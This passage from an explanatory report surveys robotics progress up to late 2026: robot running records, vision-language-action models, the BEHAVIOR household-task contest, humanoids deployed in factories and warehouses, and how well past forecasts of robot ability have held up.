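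Mass is in kilograms and speed in kilometres an hour. The part in brackets accounts for the largest animals not being the fastest. For a mammal weighing 36 kilograms, as BP2 does, the formula gives about 60 kilometres an hour. BP2 reached 39 outdoors and 48 on a treadmill. For 55 kilograms, the weight of the 2025 Tiangong, the formula gives about 62. The 2026 version averaged almost 42 over its fastest 100 metres, and Bolt's peak was only about 44. In 2012 a captive cheetah named Sarah covered 100 metres in 5.95 seconds, 2.7 seconds faster than the 2026 Tiangong.

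The records therefore change the 2024 conclusion only for speed on a prepared course, and only in comparison with people. The half-marathons show that a humanoid can now run fast for 50 minutes, which humanoids couldn't do in 2024, but not how far it could run without help. Exceptional human athletes run hundreds of kilometres over several days, including on rough ground.

The results are even weaker evidence of agility and robustness. Parunchaya Jamkrajang, a sports scientist in Thailand, told Reuters that turning, or deciding to slow down before hitting something, would be more impressive than further gains in speed. Burden and colleagues note that animals run through mud, snow and rubble and over obstacles taller than themselves. Some keep going after losing a leg. A robot that ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds on a flat track might not finish the same distance on any of that terrain.

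Training on rough ground might close part of this gap, but designing for speed can make other abilities worse. Engineers at Harvard built HAMR-Jr, a robot small enough to stand on a penny that sprints about as fast as a cheetah for its size. According to CU Boulder's *Robots can’t outrun animals (yet). A new study explores why*, it moves less well sideways or over bumps, while a cockroach can run over gravel, climb walls and squeeze through cracks. *Draft* (2026) compares simulated robot designs, with names such as bear and cheetah, on speed, the height of steps they can climb, recovery from a push, and efficiency. No design was best on all four measures.

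The records also fit Burden's view that once engineers know how their machine will be judged, they can start "squeezing that metric for everything it's got". In a race the metric is time, and running times fell by more than two-thirds in one year. No comparable metric exists for crossing a field of rubble with a damaged leg, partly because the result would depend on the rubble and the damage. Teams could agree on a standard course, like DARPA's in 2015, but they would then have an incentive to build a robot for that course.

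## 2022 to 2026: robots trained for many tasks

A controller trained to sprint can't pick up a cup. Since 2022, several laboratories have tried to train a single neural network for many tasks, so that a person could tell a robot in words what to do. Most of these networks are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. By late 2026, they could fold laundry and pack boxes after training on examples of each task. In the main contest for long household tasks, which takes place in simulation, the second-best entry failed more often than it succeeded.

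### RT-1 and RT-2

Google introduced RT-1 in December 2022. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, report that it learned from about 130,000 recorded attempts by 13 robots of the same type. The network had only 35 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). When Google's researchers trained it on less data, they found that the variety of the data mattered more than the amount.

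RT-2, which followed in July 2023, had billions of parameters. Google took a network already trained on images and text from the web and trained it further on a mix of web data and robot recordings. Google divided the range of each movement into numbered steps, and the network output the step numbers as it would output words.

Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* describes a well-known test in which researchers put a can of Coca-Cola on a counter with photographs of Snoop Dogg, Tom Cruise and Taylor Swift, and told a robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. The robot moved it to her picture, even though she appeared nowhere in the robot recordings used in its training.

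The network had learned to recognize Taylor Swift from web data. Moving a can was a routine task that these robots had learned from demonstrations. The web has many pictures of Swift but hardly any data on how hard to grip a can.

### From pictures to movements

Training begins with demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot through a task while a computer records the camera images, joint angles and commands. The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in simulated homes, provides 200 demonstrations for each of its 100 household tasks, which range from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. The demonstrations total 1,950 hours, with data recorded 30 times a second.

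Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, describe a model they trained on these demonstrations. They built it on π0.5, a model that the American company Physical Intelligence released in 2025. It produces movements in four steps:

1. A head camera and two wrist cameras each supply an image of 224 by 224 pixels. An encoder divides each image into 256 patches and converts every patch into a list of numbers.
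2. The program converts the joint angles and the task into similar lists. In the original π0.5, the task is a written instruction.
3. A transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, relates all the lists to one another, so that the word "cup" can affect how it processes the patches that show a cup.
4. A smaller network uses the result to produce the next 30 movements. Each movement consists of 21 numbers: three for the wheeled base, two for the torso, and eight for each arm and its gripper.

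At 30 movements a second, the sequence covers one second. Producing movements in sequences helps because a large network may run only a few times a second, while a robot needs tens of commands a second to move smoothly. But the robot then acts on an old picture, so if a cup starts to tip just after a sequence begins, the network can't respond until it produces the next one. The table tennis robot Ace, by comparison, responds in about 20 milliseconds.

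The network also has to cope with people who do the same task differently. Suppose half the demonstrators reach past the left side of a vase and half past the right. A network that learned their average movement would knock the vase over. π0.5 avoids this by a method called flow matching. During training, the program mixes each demonstrated movement with random noise:

mixture = t × noise + (1 − t) × movement

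When t is 1, the mixture is pure noise, and when t is 0, it is the demonstrated movement. The network learns to estimate the difference, noise − movement, from the mixture and the camera images. To produce a new movement, the program starts from pure noise and subtracts this difference a little at a time. For example, if one of the numbers starts at 1.4 and the demonstrated value is 0.4, the difference is 1, and subtracting 0.1 ten times turns 1.4 into 0.4. Some random starting points lead to a movement past the left of the vase and some to a movement past the right, but few lead to the middle.

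A robot that only imitates people also learns their hesitations and gets little practice at correcting its own mistakes. Physical Intelligence therefore added a form of reinforcement learning called RECAP. It uses a critic, a network that estimates likely outcomes, like the one used in Ace's training. If a movement leads to a better result than the critic estimated, the program labels it as better than expected. The model trains on demonstrations, its own attempts and human corrections, all labeled this way. When the robot is working, the program prompts the model for movements that are better than expected. The company used RECAP for folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. According to Kadam and Parsa, the method more than doubled output on the hardest of these tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. The Chinese method RL-100 works similarly.

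### What the developers report

In April 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a model that could perform tasks absent from its training data. *π0.7* (2026) cites its use of unfamiliar kitchen appliances as an example, but calls such results only "the first signs" of an ability to recombine skills. The Decoder reports that the model folded T-shirts with a two-armed industrial robot in 80 per cent of attempts, although the company had no recordings of that robot folding anything. The company says this matches the performance of experienced operators steering the same robot for the first time. As with RL-100, the people in the comparison were controlling a robot, not folding shirts by hand. The transfer to a different robot is still an advance, because engineers used to train a separate controller for each machine.

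An earlier model, π0.6, ran a robot at a San Francisco laundry without help 92 per cent of the time and packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). Supervising the laundry robot for the other 8 per cent would take a person about 38 minutes of an eight-hour shift, so one attendant could look after a dozen robots if no two needed help at the same time.

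Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes a humanoid that walked to a table, picked up a watering can and placed it in a bin on a low shelf. The model also ties knots and seals plastic bags with a five-fingered hand that has 22 degrees of freedom. A separate model plans tasks lasting several minutes. Engineers can adapt a smaller version to a new two-armed robot with fewer than 200 examples. Parada concedes that the robots still need to move faster, and the announcement gives no success rates. Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'* adds that Google had trained the model for every task in its demonstration video, so the video shows a wide range of learned skills but doesn't test unfamiliar tasks.

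Other developers' models differ mainly in their training data. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 was trained on 20,000 hours of first-person video recorded by people. The Chinese model LingBot-VLA was trained on about 20,000 hours of robot data. Qwen-VLA, another Chinese model, handles both navigation and manipulation and was trained on 7.2 million simulated movement sequences. The American company Generalist claims that its GEN-1 model succeeds at simple physical tasks 99 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for earlier models, using one hour of robot data for each result.

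Figure, another American company, has published two endurance runs by its humanoid, Figure 03. Newsbeast reports that the robots took turns sorting parcels for about 200 hours and handled nearly 250,000, according to the company. That is about 1,250 an hour, or one every 2.9 seconds if a single robot worked at a time. The rate would be impressive, but nobody can compare it with a person's without knowing how many parcels the robots missorted.

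In October 2026 a Figure 03 humanoid walked 679 kilometres on a treadmill in 13 days. According to posts by Figure's chief executive, it covered about 560 kilometres in the first nine days and 119 in the next four, so its daily distance fell by about half. It is unclear from the posts whether it walked more slowly or stood still for longer. Newsbeast notes that repetitive walking under controlled conditions differs greatly from work among obstacles and people. The run is good evidence that the robot's legs are durable, which was in doubt after most humanoids broke down during the 2025 half-marathon.

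Outsiders will soon be able to check more of these claims. On 13 October 2026, Physical Intelligence and Generalist both opened waiting lists for developers who want to use their models. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) says that customers upload recordings of their task, train the company's model further on them and run it on their own robots. Setting up a new task this way takes less work than building a controller from scratch, but 中村 (2026), in *AIの土台を作る企業、現場で育てる企業*, notes that customers still have to connect the robot, test it on site and deal with its failures. If a robot keeps dropping clothes, for example, they may need to record more demonstrations of gripping them.

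### Tests by outsiders

General-purpose robots are hard to test because the result depends on which tasks and rooms the testers choose. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) describes a network of seven academic institutions whose members chose their own tasks and surroundings. They compared seven models on real robot arms in more than 600 paired trials. In each pair, a tester who didn't know which model was which judged which one performed better. The resulting ranking is hard to manipulate because there is no fixed list of tasks that developers could tune a model to. But it doesn't show how often the best model succeeds. A model that folds only two shirts out of ten would still rank first if its rivals folded one.

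Stanford's *2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge* measures a robot's success at 100 tasks in seven simulated homes, up from 50 tasks in three homes the year before. The robot has wheels, two arms and three cameras, and nobody may help it during a trial. Each task has a list of conditions, such as the fridge being closed with the food inside, and a trial's score is the fraction of them the robot meets.

| Entry | Trials | Average score | All conditions met | Who ran the test |
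|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 winner | 50 tasks × 10 | 0.260 | No figure | Organisers |
| 2026 second place | 100 tasks × 20 | 0.615 | 41.2% | Organisers |
| 2026 ninth place, trained model alone | 100 tasks × 10 | 0.392 | No figure | The team |
| 2026 ninth place, with a language model on 14 tasks | 100 tasks × 10 | 0.446 | 27.3% | The team |

*WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the second-place entry, from the Shenzhen company Intellifusion. The entry's average score was more than twice that of the previous year's winner, on a wider range of tasks and with less time for each. Its score and success rate imply that its failed trials met about 35 per cent of their conditions on average. The robot often did part of the job, which may be useful when it is putting away twenty toys but not when it is cooking a meal.

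The time limit was one and a half times the average human demonstration, which lasted just under six minutes. The demonstrations again came from people steering the robot, so a successful trial took at most 50 per cent longer than an average remote operator, and probably many times longer than a person would take in a real kitchen.

The contest is also easier than housework in one respect, since every team had 200 demonstrations of every task and the test changes only the starting arrangement. Larchenko and colleagues replaced the written instruction with a learned code for each of the 100 tasks, so their robot could not be told to do any other task. The 41 per cent success rate is therefore for tasks that had already been demonstrated, started from new arrangements.

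The best evidence on how robots perform in unfamiliar homes comes from Physical Intelligence's own experiments with π0.5. Kadam and Parsa report that data from other robots and other places was important for its performance there. Web data helped mainly with objects missing from the robot recordings, and its effect on overall success was not statistically significant. Kadam and Parsa also cite evidence that some models with near-perfect scores on standard tests fail after small changes to the scene. The T-shirt controller similarly failed all eight attempts after its laboratory moved the furniture.

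Another 2026 contest, RoboEval, shows how much the length of a task matters. Its tasks are much shorter, and *Off-Policy RL with Online Inference Tuning* (Larchenko, 2026) reports that the winning model succeeded in 99.3 per cent of trials. The organisers tested the models on 1,000 new starting arrangements for each task, and the second- and third-placed teams also reached about 99 per cent. In the same month, a team led by Larchenko, who built the winning RoboEval model, came ninth in the BEHAVIOR Challenge with 27.3 per cent.

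### A language model at the controls

Larchenko and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model that OpenAI released in September 2026, to control the robot on 14 tasks where their trained model had done badly. Without retraining, Astra scored 0.639 on these tasks, against 0.108 for the trained model. Before the test, Astra practised each task in a simulator, where it could save a scene, try a difficult grasp, compare its attempt with human demonstrations and go back to the saved scene. It then wrote a procedure for later copies of itself to use.

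During a trial, Astra wrote short programs that measured the positions of objects and sent goals such as "move the gripper here" to an ordinary controller, which calculated the joint movements. In the last two days of practice, Astra succeeded in eight of 17 first attempts at new arrangements.

Moravec expected robots to acquire reasoning last, after learning to move well, but here reasoning made up for poor learned movement. The simulation helped a great deal, though. It paused while Astra worked out what to do, whereas a real pan would keep burning. Its simulated cameras also let Astra measure positions to within about a thousandth of a millimetre, while real depth cameras are commonly wrong by a millimetre or more. A typical trial cost tens of dollars and took 38 minutes, about 17 times longer than the robot's movements would take in real time. Some of the delay may come from the simulator,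 which runs slower than real time.

A separate group, SenseNova, gave Astra prepared notes for all 100 tasks and reported success in 37 per cent of trials. It ran only one trial per task, so the true rate could easily be as low as 28 per cent or as high as 47 per cent. Preparation and testing took more than 400 minutes per task.

### How small failure rates add up

Suppose a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, and each step fails independently. The chance of completing the task is the success rate of one step raised to the 20th power. If each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time, the robot completes 36 per cent of tasks. At 99 per cent it completes 82 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent it completes 98 per cent. A household robot doing this task once a day would fail about 66 times a year at 99 per cent a step, and about seven times at 99.9 per cent.

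This calculation assumes that one failure ruins the task. People drop things constantly and pick them up again. If a robot succeeds at a step with probability p, notices a failure with probability d, and then tries the step once more with the same chance of success, the step's overall success rate is:

p + (1 − p) × d × p

With p = 0.95 and d = 0.5, this gives 0.974 for the step and 59 per cent for the task.

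| Success per step, first try | Task success with no recovery | Half of failures noticed and retried | All failures noticed and retried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 59% | 95% |
| 99% | 82% | 90% | 99.8% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 99% | Over 99.99% |

A robot that succeeds 95 per cent of the time and detects every failure does better than one that succeeds 99 per cent of the time and detects only half of its failures. Recovery should therefore be an easy way to improve a robot, but Larchenko and colleagues found it hard to teach. Many of their trials ended after a single failed grasp. The operators seldom failed during demonstrations, so the robot had almost no recoveries to imitate.

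The researchers tried several remedies. For turning on a radio, they generated examples of recovery from the robot's actual failures, which raised the success rate from about 50 per cent to between 60 and 75 per cent. For setting up a coffee station, 70 short corrections by human operators raised the average score from 0.267 to 0.367, though a difference that large would arise by chance about 13 per cent of the time. They then had Astra take over briefly whenever the trained model got stuck. Astra had solved every short recovery exercise they had given it, but they could not attribute any gain to its interventions. On two tasks that require attaching parts, the score stayed at zero because Astra handed control back to a model that couldn't do the precise step.

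That last result shows where the formula overestimates the chance of success. It assumes that a second try is as likely to succeed as the first, but a robot that misjudges a shiny handle will probably misjudge it again. Some failures, like a broken egg, allow no second try. Retries also take time, and the BEHAVIOR robots had a time limit.

A robot can have trouble noticing that it has failed. Most vision-language-action models work only from the current camera images, and a closed fridge looks the same before and after the robot has put the food in. He et al. also gave their model two earlier sets of images, going back two seconds, and a separate program that estimates how far the task has progressed.

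We can't calculate the success rate of each step from the 41.2 per cent success in the BEHAVIOR Challenge. Twenty independent steps at 96 per cent would give about that figure, but so would a robot that always succeeds at 41 tasks and never at the rest. Larchenko's trained model scored at least 0.75 on 13 tasks and zero on eight, which suggests a mixture of the two. More reliable grasping would help with most tasks, but those on which the robot scores zero may require a skill it doesn't have.

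### Data, touch and scale

Roboticists disagree about what would close these gaps. Ken Goldberg, of the University of California, Berkeley, argued in Science Robotics in 2025 that robots lack data. He estimates that a person would need 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. Someone reading 240 words a minute, day and night, would read about 13 trillion words in that time. The 10,000 hours of robot data used to train π0, the predecessor of π0.5, amount to 1.1 years.

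The comparison gives an idea of the gap, but it doesn't show how much data a robot needs. An hour of video isn't equivalent to an hour of reading, and nobody has shown that physical skill requires as many hours as language does. A six-year-old child can dress and pour a drink after fewer than 30,000 waking hours. Moravec would reply that hundreds of millions of years of evolution shaped the child's brain, while a robot's network may have to learn from data what evolution gave the child.

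Goldberg's remedy is what he calls good old-fashioned engineering, which means using geometry, physics and conventional control to make robots reliable enough for paid work. The robots can then collect data while they work, roughly as Waymo's cars did. If 25,000 robots recorded their work around the clock, they would accumulate 100,000 years of data in four years. But factory robots mostly repeat one job, and the RT-1 paper found that variety in the data mattered more than volume, so even a huge number of these recordings would teach a robot little about other tasks.

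In a 2025 essay, Rodney Brooks argued that today's humanoids won't learn dexterity from video of people at work, because video doesn't record touch, including how hard fingers press. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. Brooks cites an experiment in which a person with anaesthetised fingertips could still light a match, but took several times as long. He adds that speech and image recognition succeeded partly because engineers had carefully designed ways to capture sound and pictures, and that they have no comparable tradition of recording touch.

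The BEHAVIOR results offer him some support. Astra received no contact or force signals, so it had to judge from images and finger positions whether a grasp was holding. Larchenko's team complained most often about failed grasps, and the tasks that required precise attachment scored zero. But human operators completed all 100 tasks for the demonstrations without ever touching the objects, so touch can't be necessary for these tasks, at least in simulation. It might still make a robot faster and more reliable. The match experiment also suggests that touch helps with speed, since the person still managed to light the match.

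Those who favour scale think that more robot data, simulation and human video will be enough. Several measurements support this view. Kadam and Parsa report that LingBot-VLA improved steadily as its training data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. *Openpi Comet* (2025), on the runner-up in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, also reports gains from more initial training and more later training for the contest. On the 50 tasks that appeared in both years, Larchenko's score rose from 0.260 to 0.371 after much longer training. He and his colleagues also added demonstrations of 50 new tasks and fixed errors in their program, so we can't attribute the whole rise to longer training.

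Human video is attractive as training data because collecting it requires no robots. Physical Intelligence studied how its models transfer skills from such video to robots as the models scale up. A newer company, Nature Will (2026), says it trained its Natura-1 model on over a million hours of first-person data. That is about 114 years, which would shrink Goldberg's gap from a factor of nearly 90,000 to under 900. The announcement shows that a company can gather this much data, but it includes no success rates, so it doesn't show how much the data improves a robot.

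The best test of the video argument so far is probably the BEHAVIOR Challenge. He and colleagues scored 0.615, while Larchenko and colleagues scored 0.392 after training on the same 20,000 demonstrations. He and colleagues started from Cosmos 3, which NVIDIA had trained on large amounts of video. It predicts both how the camera images will change and what the robot should do. They also cite experiments on a related model, Fast-WAM, in which removing video prediction during training hurt performance more than removing it while the robot was working. This suggests that predicting video teaches a network something useful about how objects move. But He and colleagues also used a much larger network and separate adjustments for different skills, so video may account for only part of their lead.

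A shortage of robot data isn't the only limit on progress, because a different method got much better results from the same demonstrations. The scaling results are promising but cover a narrow range. They go from 3,000 to 20,000 hours of data, about a sevenfold increase, and no one has measured whether the gains continue over another sevenfold increase, let alone up to 100,000 years.

### Humanoids at work

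According to City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors*, manufacturers shipped nearly 25,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. By comparison, factories install about 300,000 conventional industrial robots in half a year. The Chinese company AgiBot delivered its 20,000th robot in September.

Novyny.LIVE's *Humanoid robots are officially here* reports that the Chinese company UBTech had sent hundreds of its Walker S2 humanoids to industrial sites by November 2025, but it doesn't include what work they did there, and shipments alone don't show that robots are working. The best-documented cases have a named customer and a count of hours worked or objects handled. eKriti's *Αυτό το ανθρωποειδές ρομπότ έχει ήδη μετακινήσει 100.000 κιβώτια* covers one at a warehouse in Georgia, Entrepreneur en Español's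 *Los robots humanoides están por llegar al trabajo* covers one at a BMW factory in South Carolina, and City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* covers one at a Chinese maker of wheel bearings.

| Robot and customer | Work | Amount reported | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit, GXO Logistics | Putting containers on conveyors | Over 100,000 containers | Paid service since 2024 |
| Figure 02, BMW | Placing sheet metal for welding | Over 1,250 hours in 11 months | Trial completed |
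| Kuavo, ZhaoFeng | Loading bearing parts into machines | Over 60,000 parts in about 1,000 hours | In use, 15 robots |

These are modest amounts of work. A person moving one container a minute would match Digit's total in about 1,700 hours, less than a working year. Figure 02 averaged 26 hours a week at BMW.

ZhaoFeng's figures allow the closest comparison with people. A Kuavo takes 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, a skilled worker about 15 and a fixed robot arm as little as 10. One skilled worker could have loaded all 60,000 parts in 250 hours, or about six 40-hour weeks. The robots succeed more than 98 per cent of the time, so one that loads a part every 37.5 seconds would fail at most about 15 times in an eight-hour shift.

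The factory accepts this because it changes its production lines often, and a fixed arm can't simply move to the next job. The 15 robots handle more than ten types of part, but at first they couldn't grip the parts steadily and needed about 15,000 practice grasps. They then needed more data to cope with the oil stains, passing workers and changing light on the factory floor. City News Service expects that the robots won't be able to do jobs such as welding, painting and assembling wiring for at least another eight years.

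Larger orders are for similar work. GXO plans to put Digit into two more American warehouses in early 2027. The British company Humanoid expects to deploy 1,000 to 2,000 robots at the German parts maker Schaeffler's plants by 2032, according to Reuters' *Humanoid to deploy up to 2,000 robots at Schaeffler plants* (2026). The first phase will run from December 2026 to June 2027 at two sites, and the robots will handle boxes at one of them.

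## Does the trend support expecting broader ability within decades?

In late 2026, humanoid robots in commercial use mostly move boxes and load parts, and according to the best available figures, they work more slowly than people. Predicting that such robots will do most kinds of physical work by the 2040s resembles forecasts that AI researchers have made for sixty years, and many of the dates in those forecasts have passed.

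### Forecasts that have come due

In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". By 1985 factory arms could repeat recorded movements and Raibert's one-legged machine could hop across a laboratory floor. The forecast is now 41 years overdue. Simon had recognized that physical work would be difficult. In a 1960 essay, he expected machines to match the flexibility of the human brain long before that of human eyes, hands and legs. He was roughly right about the order, but he badly underestimated how long it would all take.

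Moravec gave separate dates for computers and robots. In 1998 he forecast that computers with the power of a human brain, which he put at 100 million MIPS (100 trillion instructions a second), would cost about $1,000 by the 2020s. In 2025 Nvidia launched a graphics card, the RTX 5090, that does about 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second. Its list price was $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1998 money. The card reaches this speed only by doing thousands of similar calculations at once, so it isn't the all-purpose computer Moravec had in mind. But neural networks consist of calculations like these, so his date was about right for the robots that use them.

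Memory is further behind. Moravec estimated that the brain stores about 100 million megabytes, or one for each MIPS, and noted that computers had kept roughly the same ratio throughout their history. The Nvidia card has about 32,000 megabytes, roughly 1/3,000 of that estimate. If robots need as much memory as a brain, the hardware for them isn't cheap yet.

In Scientific American, Hans Moravec expected that by 2010 there would be "universal robots" as big as people that could do almost any simple chore, from dusting to taking out the rubbish. He thought these lizard-level machines would need 5,000 MIPS. Fast desktop computers passed that figure in the early 2000s and reached about 100,000 MIPS, his figure for a mouse, around 2010. But nobody sold a universal robot in 2010, and no robot on sale today can do that range of chores without help.

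Moravec expected the process to start with a small vacuum cleaner that learns its way around a home, fits under furniture, and returns to a dock to recharge and empty its dust. Shops now sell vacuum cleaners that do all of this. Brooks writes in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that one company he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. Apart from a few recent models with a small arm for picking up socks, these sales have mostly paid for better vacuum cleaners, not for the larger machines with arms that Moravec expected to follow.

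Moravec expected the mouse-level generation, due by 2020, to learn from success and failure. Laboratory robots could do this by then, but the closest match in paid work probably came several years later, when Physical Intelligence used a training method called RECAP for laundry and espresso. Moravec was right that large computers would train on huge sets of examples and that companies would copy the results into many robots. He also correctly predicted that robots would rehearse in simulation during the 2020s, as the racing drones, the table tennis robot Ace and many running robots do. But he expected rehearsal to improve machines that could already do many chores, and its greatest successes so far are machines that do one thing.

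### Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018 Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions and has scored them every year since. Most give a date before which he predicts something will not happen.

| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's assessment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A robot gets around almost any US home, with steps and clutter | Lab demonstration not before 2026, expensive product not before 2030, affordable one not before 2035 | No lab demonstration |
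| A robot carries a parcel from a van to inside the front door | Lab demonstration not before 2025, in use not before 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
| A robot helps elderly people with several physical tasks | Not before 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one |
| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | Not before 2030, by 2040 "I hope" | Very slow progress, though suction grippers are much better |
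| Driverless taxis run in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo was in five major cities in 2025 and aimed for ten in 2026 |
| A driverless taxi takes passengers between any two points in part of a major city | Not before 2032 | Still open |

Brooks (2026) concludes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that his predictions held up well. This record is limited evidence of accuracy, because a "not before" prediction is wrong only if the event happens before the stated date. His prediction that no robot would help elderly people in several ways before 2028 will count as correct even if nobody ever builds one. Brooks now thinks he was slightly too optimistic, which is more telling because many readers in 2018 took him for a pessimist.

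The last row is an exception, because Waymo's cars were driving autonomously in several cities years before 2032. Brooks doesn't count them, because remote staff advise the cars and gig workers shut doors that passengers leave open. He has some grounds for this. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 intersections with dark traffic lights, but they sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm their next move. The requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked the streets. Even so, a service that carries paying passengers with nobody at the wheel is most of what people meant by a driverless taxi in 2018, so this prediction was probably too late.

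### Running, laundry and LEGO

AI Impacts, a research group in California, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey, in which 352 researchers took part. Three of its 32 milestones were for robots. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a separate 2019 survey, included two of those three.

| Milestone | Date with even odds, 2016 survey | Average chance of reaching it by 2029, 2019 survey | Situation in late 2026 |
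|---|---|---|---|
| A two-legged robot beats the fastest humans over 5 km of city streets | About 2028 | No figure | Robots beat the human half-marathon record in April 2026 |
| A robot folds laundry as well and as fast as a typical shop employee | About 2022 | 58% | Robots fold shirts, but developers compare them with remote operators |
| A robot assembles any LEGO set from its instructions | About 2024 | 56% | No well-known demonstration |

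Researchers' predictions about running were slightly too cautious. Honor's winning robot averaged just under 12 minutes per 5 kilometres in the half-marathon, while the best human times over 5 kilometres are around 12 and a half minutes.

Survey respondents in 2016 were too hopeful about laundry, which they expected robots to manage in about six years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that in 2019 the average respondent gave only slightly better than even odds of this happening within ten years, so the expected wait had grown. The 2019 averages come from just 16 people for laundry and 22 for LEGO, and individual answers for laundry ranged from 10 to 100 per cent. But respondents to a much larger survey in 2023 also thought robots could not yet manage laundry, though they expected it within ten years.

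The LEGO forecast is harder to judge because *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year, whether or not it chose to. Perhaps nobody has tried hard enough at the LEGO task. That explanation doesn't work for laundry, which several companies have worked on for years.

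A runner repeats nearly the same movement thousands of times, and timing the run shows immediately whether a change helped. But every crumpled shirt and every LEGO set is different. Researchers' predicted dates were too early for folding laundry and assembling LEGO, the two tasks that require hands.

### What current forecasts include

In the newest AI Impacts survey, from December 2024, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). That date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. When researchers were asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2098.

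These two dates should be almost the same, because a machine that can do every task can do the tasks in every occupation. Grace and colleagues can't explain the gap but suggest several possible causes. One is that people may think of physically handling objects when a question mentions occupations but not when it mentions tasks. If so, the 2042 date is partly a forecast about mental work, even though the definition includes physical work.

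The wording of a question can greatly change the answer. In 2023, half the respondents named the year in which machines would reach a given probability of doing every task, and half gave the probability for a given year. The first group's answers put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. That 17-year difference is nearly as large as the 19-year shift in the forecast from 2061 to 2042.

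Only about 10 per cent of the researchers contacted in 2024 replied, and Portfolio reports that the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies. In a peer-reviewed account of the 2023 survey, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that most groups had responded at similar rates, which makes a strongly biased sample less likely. The surveys cover people who publish on machine learning, few of whom build robots. But roboticists may not be much more cautious, since in a 2017 survey that Grace and colleagues cite, the median date for a nearly identical question was 2065 among roboticists and 2061 among AI experts.

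Other forecasts sound similar but leave out physical work:

| Forecast | What machines must do | Physical work included? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2024 survey | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | Yes | 2042 (even odds) |
| AI Impacts, 2024 survey | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | Yes | 2098 (even odds) |
| AI Impacts, 2023 survey | Install the electrical wiring in a new home | Yes | 2040 (even odds) |
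| AI Futures Project's forecasters | Every cognitive task, better than people | No | 2030 (median) |
| Astral Codex Ten | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | No | 2034 (even odds) |
| Brooks | Match human hands, in robots ready for use | Yes | After 2036 |

The first and fourth rows are especially easy to confuse because both surveys use the abbreviation HLMI. In AI Impacts' surveys, it means high-level machine intelligence, which covers every task. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, it means human-level machine intelligence and covers only cognitive tasks. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* also separates the date when AI could do the work from the date when it does half of it, and gives even odds that the delay will be under ten years, though this estimate is also for office work.

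Metaculus, a forecasting website, has a question about general AI that requires the system to use a robot to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions, which would still be a narrow task. The system must also pass three tests that need no robot, so the forecast is for when the last of the four is passed.

House wiring is a better guide to broad physical ability. An electrician has to drill, pull cable through gaps, work on ladders and get around obstacles left by the builders. Even so, researchers in one survey gave a 50% chance that a robot could do this by 2040, seven years before the date they gave for machines doing every task.

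### Cheaper parts, shared skills and money

Brooks is sceptical about humanoids, but in *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale* (2025) he calls this "a golden age" for putting robots to work, partly because other industries have made the parts cheap. Smartphones brought down the price of cameras and motion sensors, and electric scooters did the same for powerful motors and batteries. A $3 processor made for household appliances now outperforms the main computer of a robot from 15 years ago.

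Robots should also get cheaper as companies make more of them. In many industries, the cost of a product falls by a roughly constant percentage each time total production doubles. Going from 50,000 humanoids to 50 million takes about ten doublings. If each doubling cut the cost by 20 per cent, a $50,000 robot would end up costing about $5,400, or 11 per cent of the original cost (0.8¹⁰).

Companies that make phones, scooters and washing machines have had no reason to develop good robot hands, because their products don't use them. Mass production would make today's hands cheaper but not more skilful. Cheap robots could still help indirectly, because a laboratory that can afford a hundred of them can collect training data faster than one with five.

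Robots can also share what they learn, as when Physical Intelligence's π0.7 folded shirts with an unfamiliar robot. Sharing also spreads faults, as in Waymo's recalls, and it can't supply a skill that no robot has. For instance, copying a model that scores zero at attaching parts in the BEHAVIOR Challenge wouldn't give other robots that skill.

Money is less of a constraint than it used to be. Brooks quotes a December 2025 Wall Street Journal report that billions of dollars were going to humanoid companies, though many of their leaders thought the robots were overhyped. One founder, Kaan Dogrusoz of Weave Robotics, compared humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed hand-held computer. That comparison gives some reason for hope, because the idea succeeded once the parts improved. Apple launched the iPhone in 2007, 14 years after the Newton.

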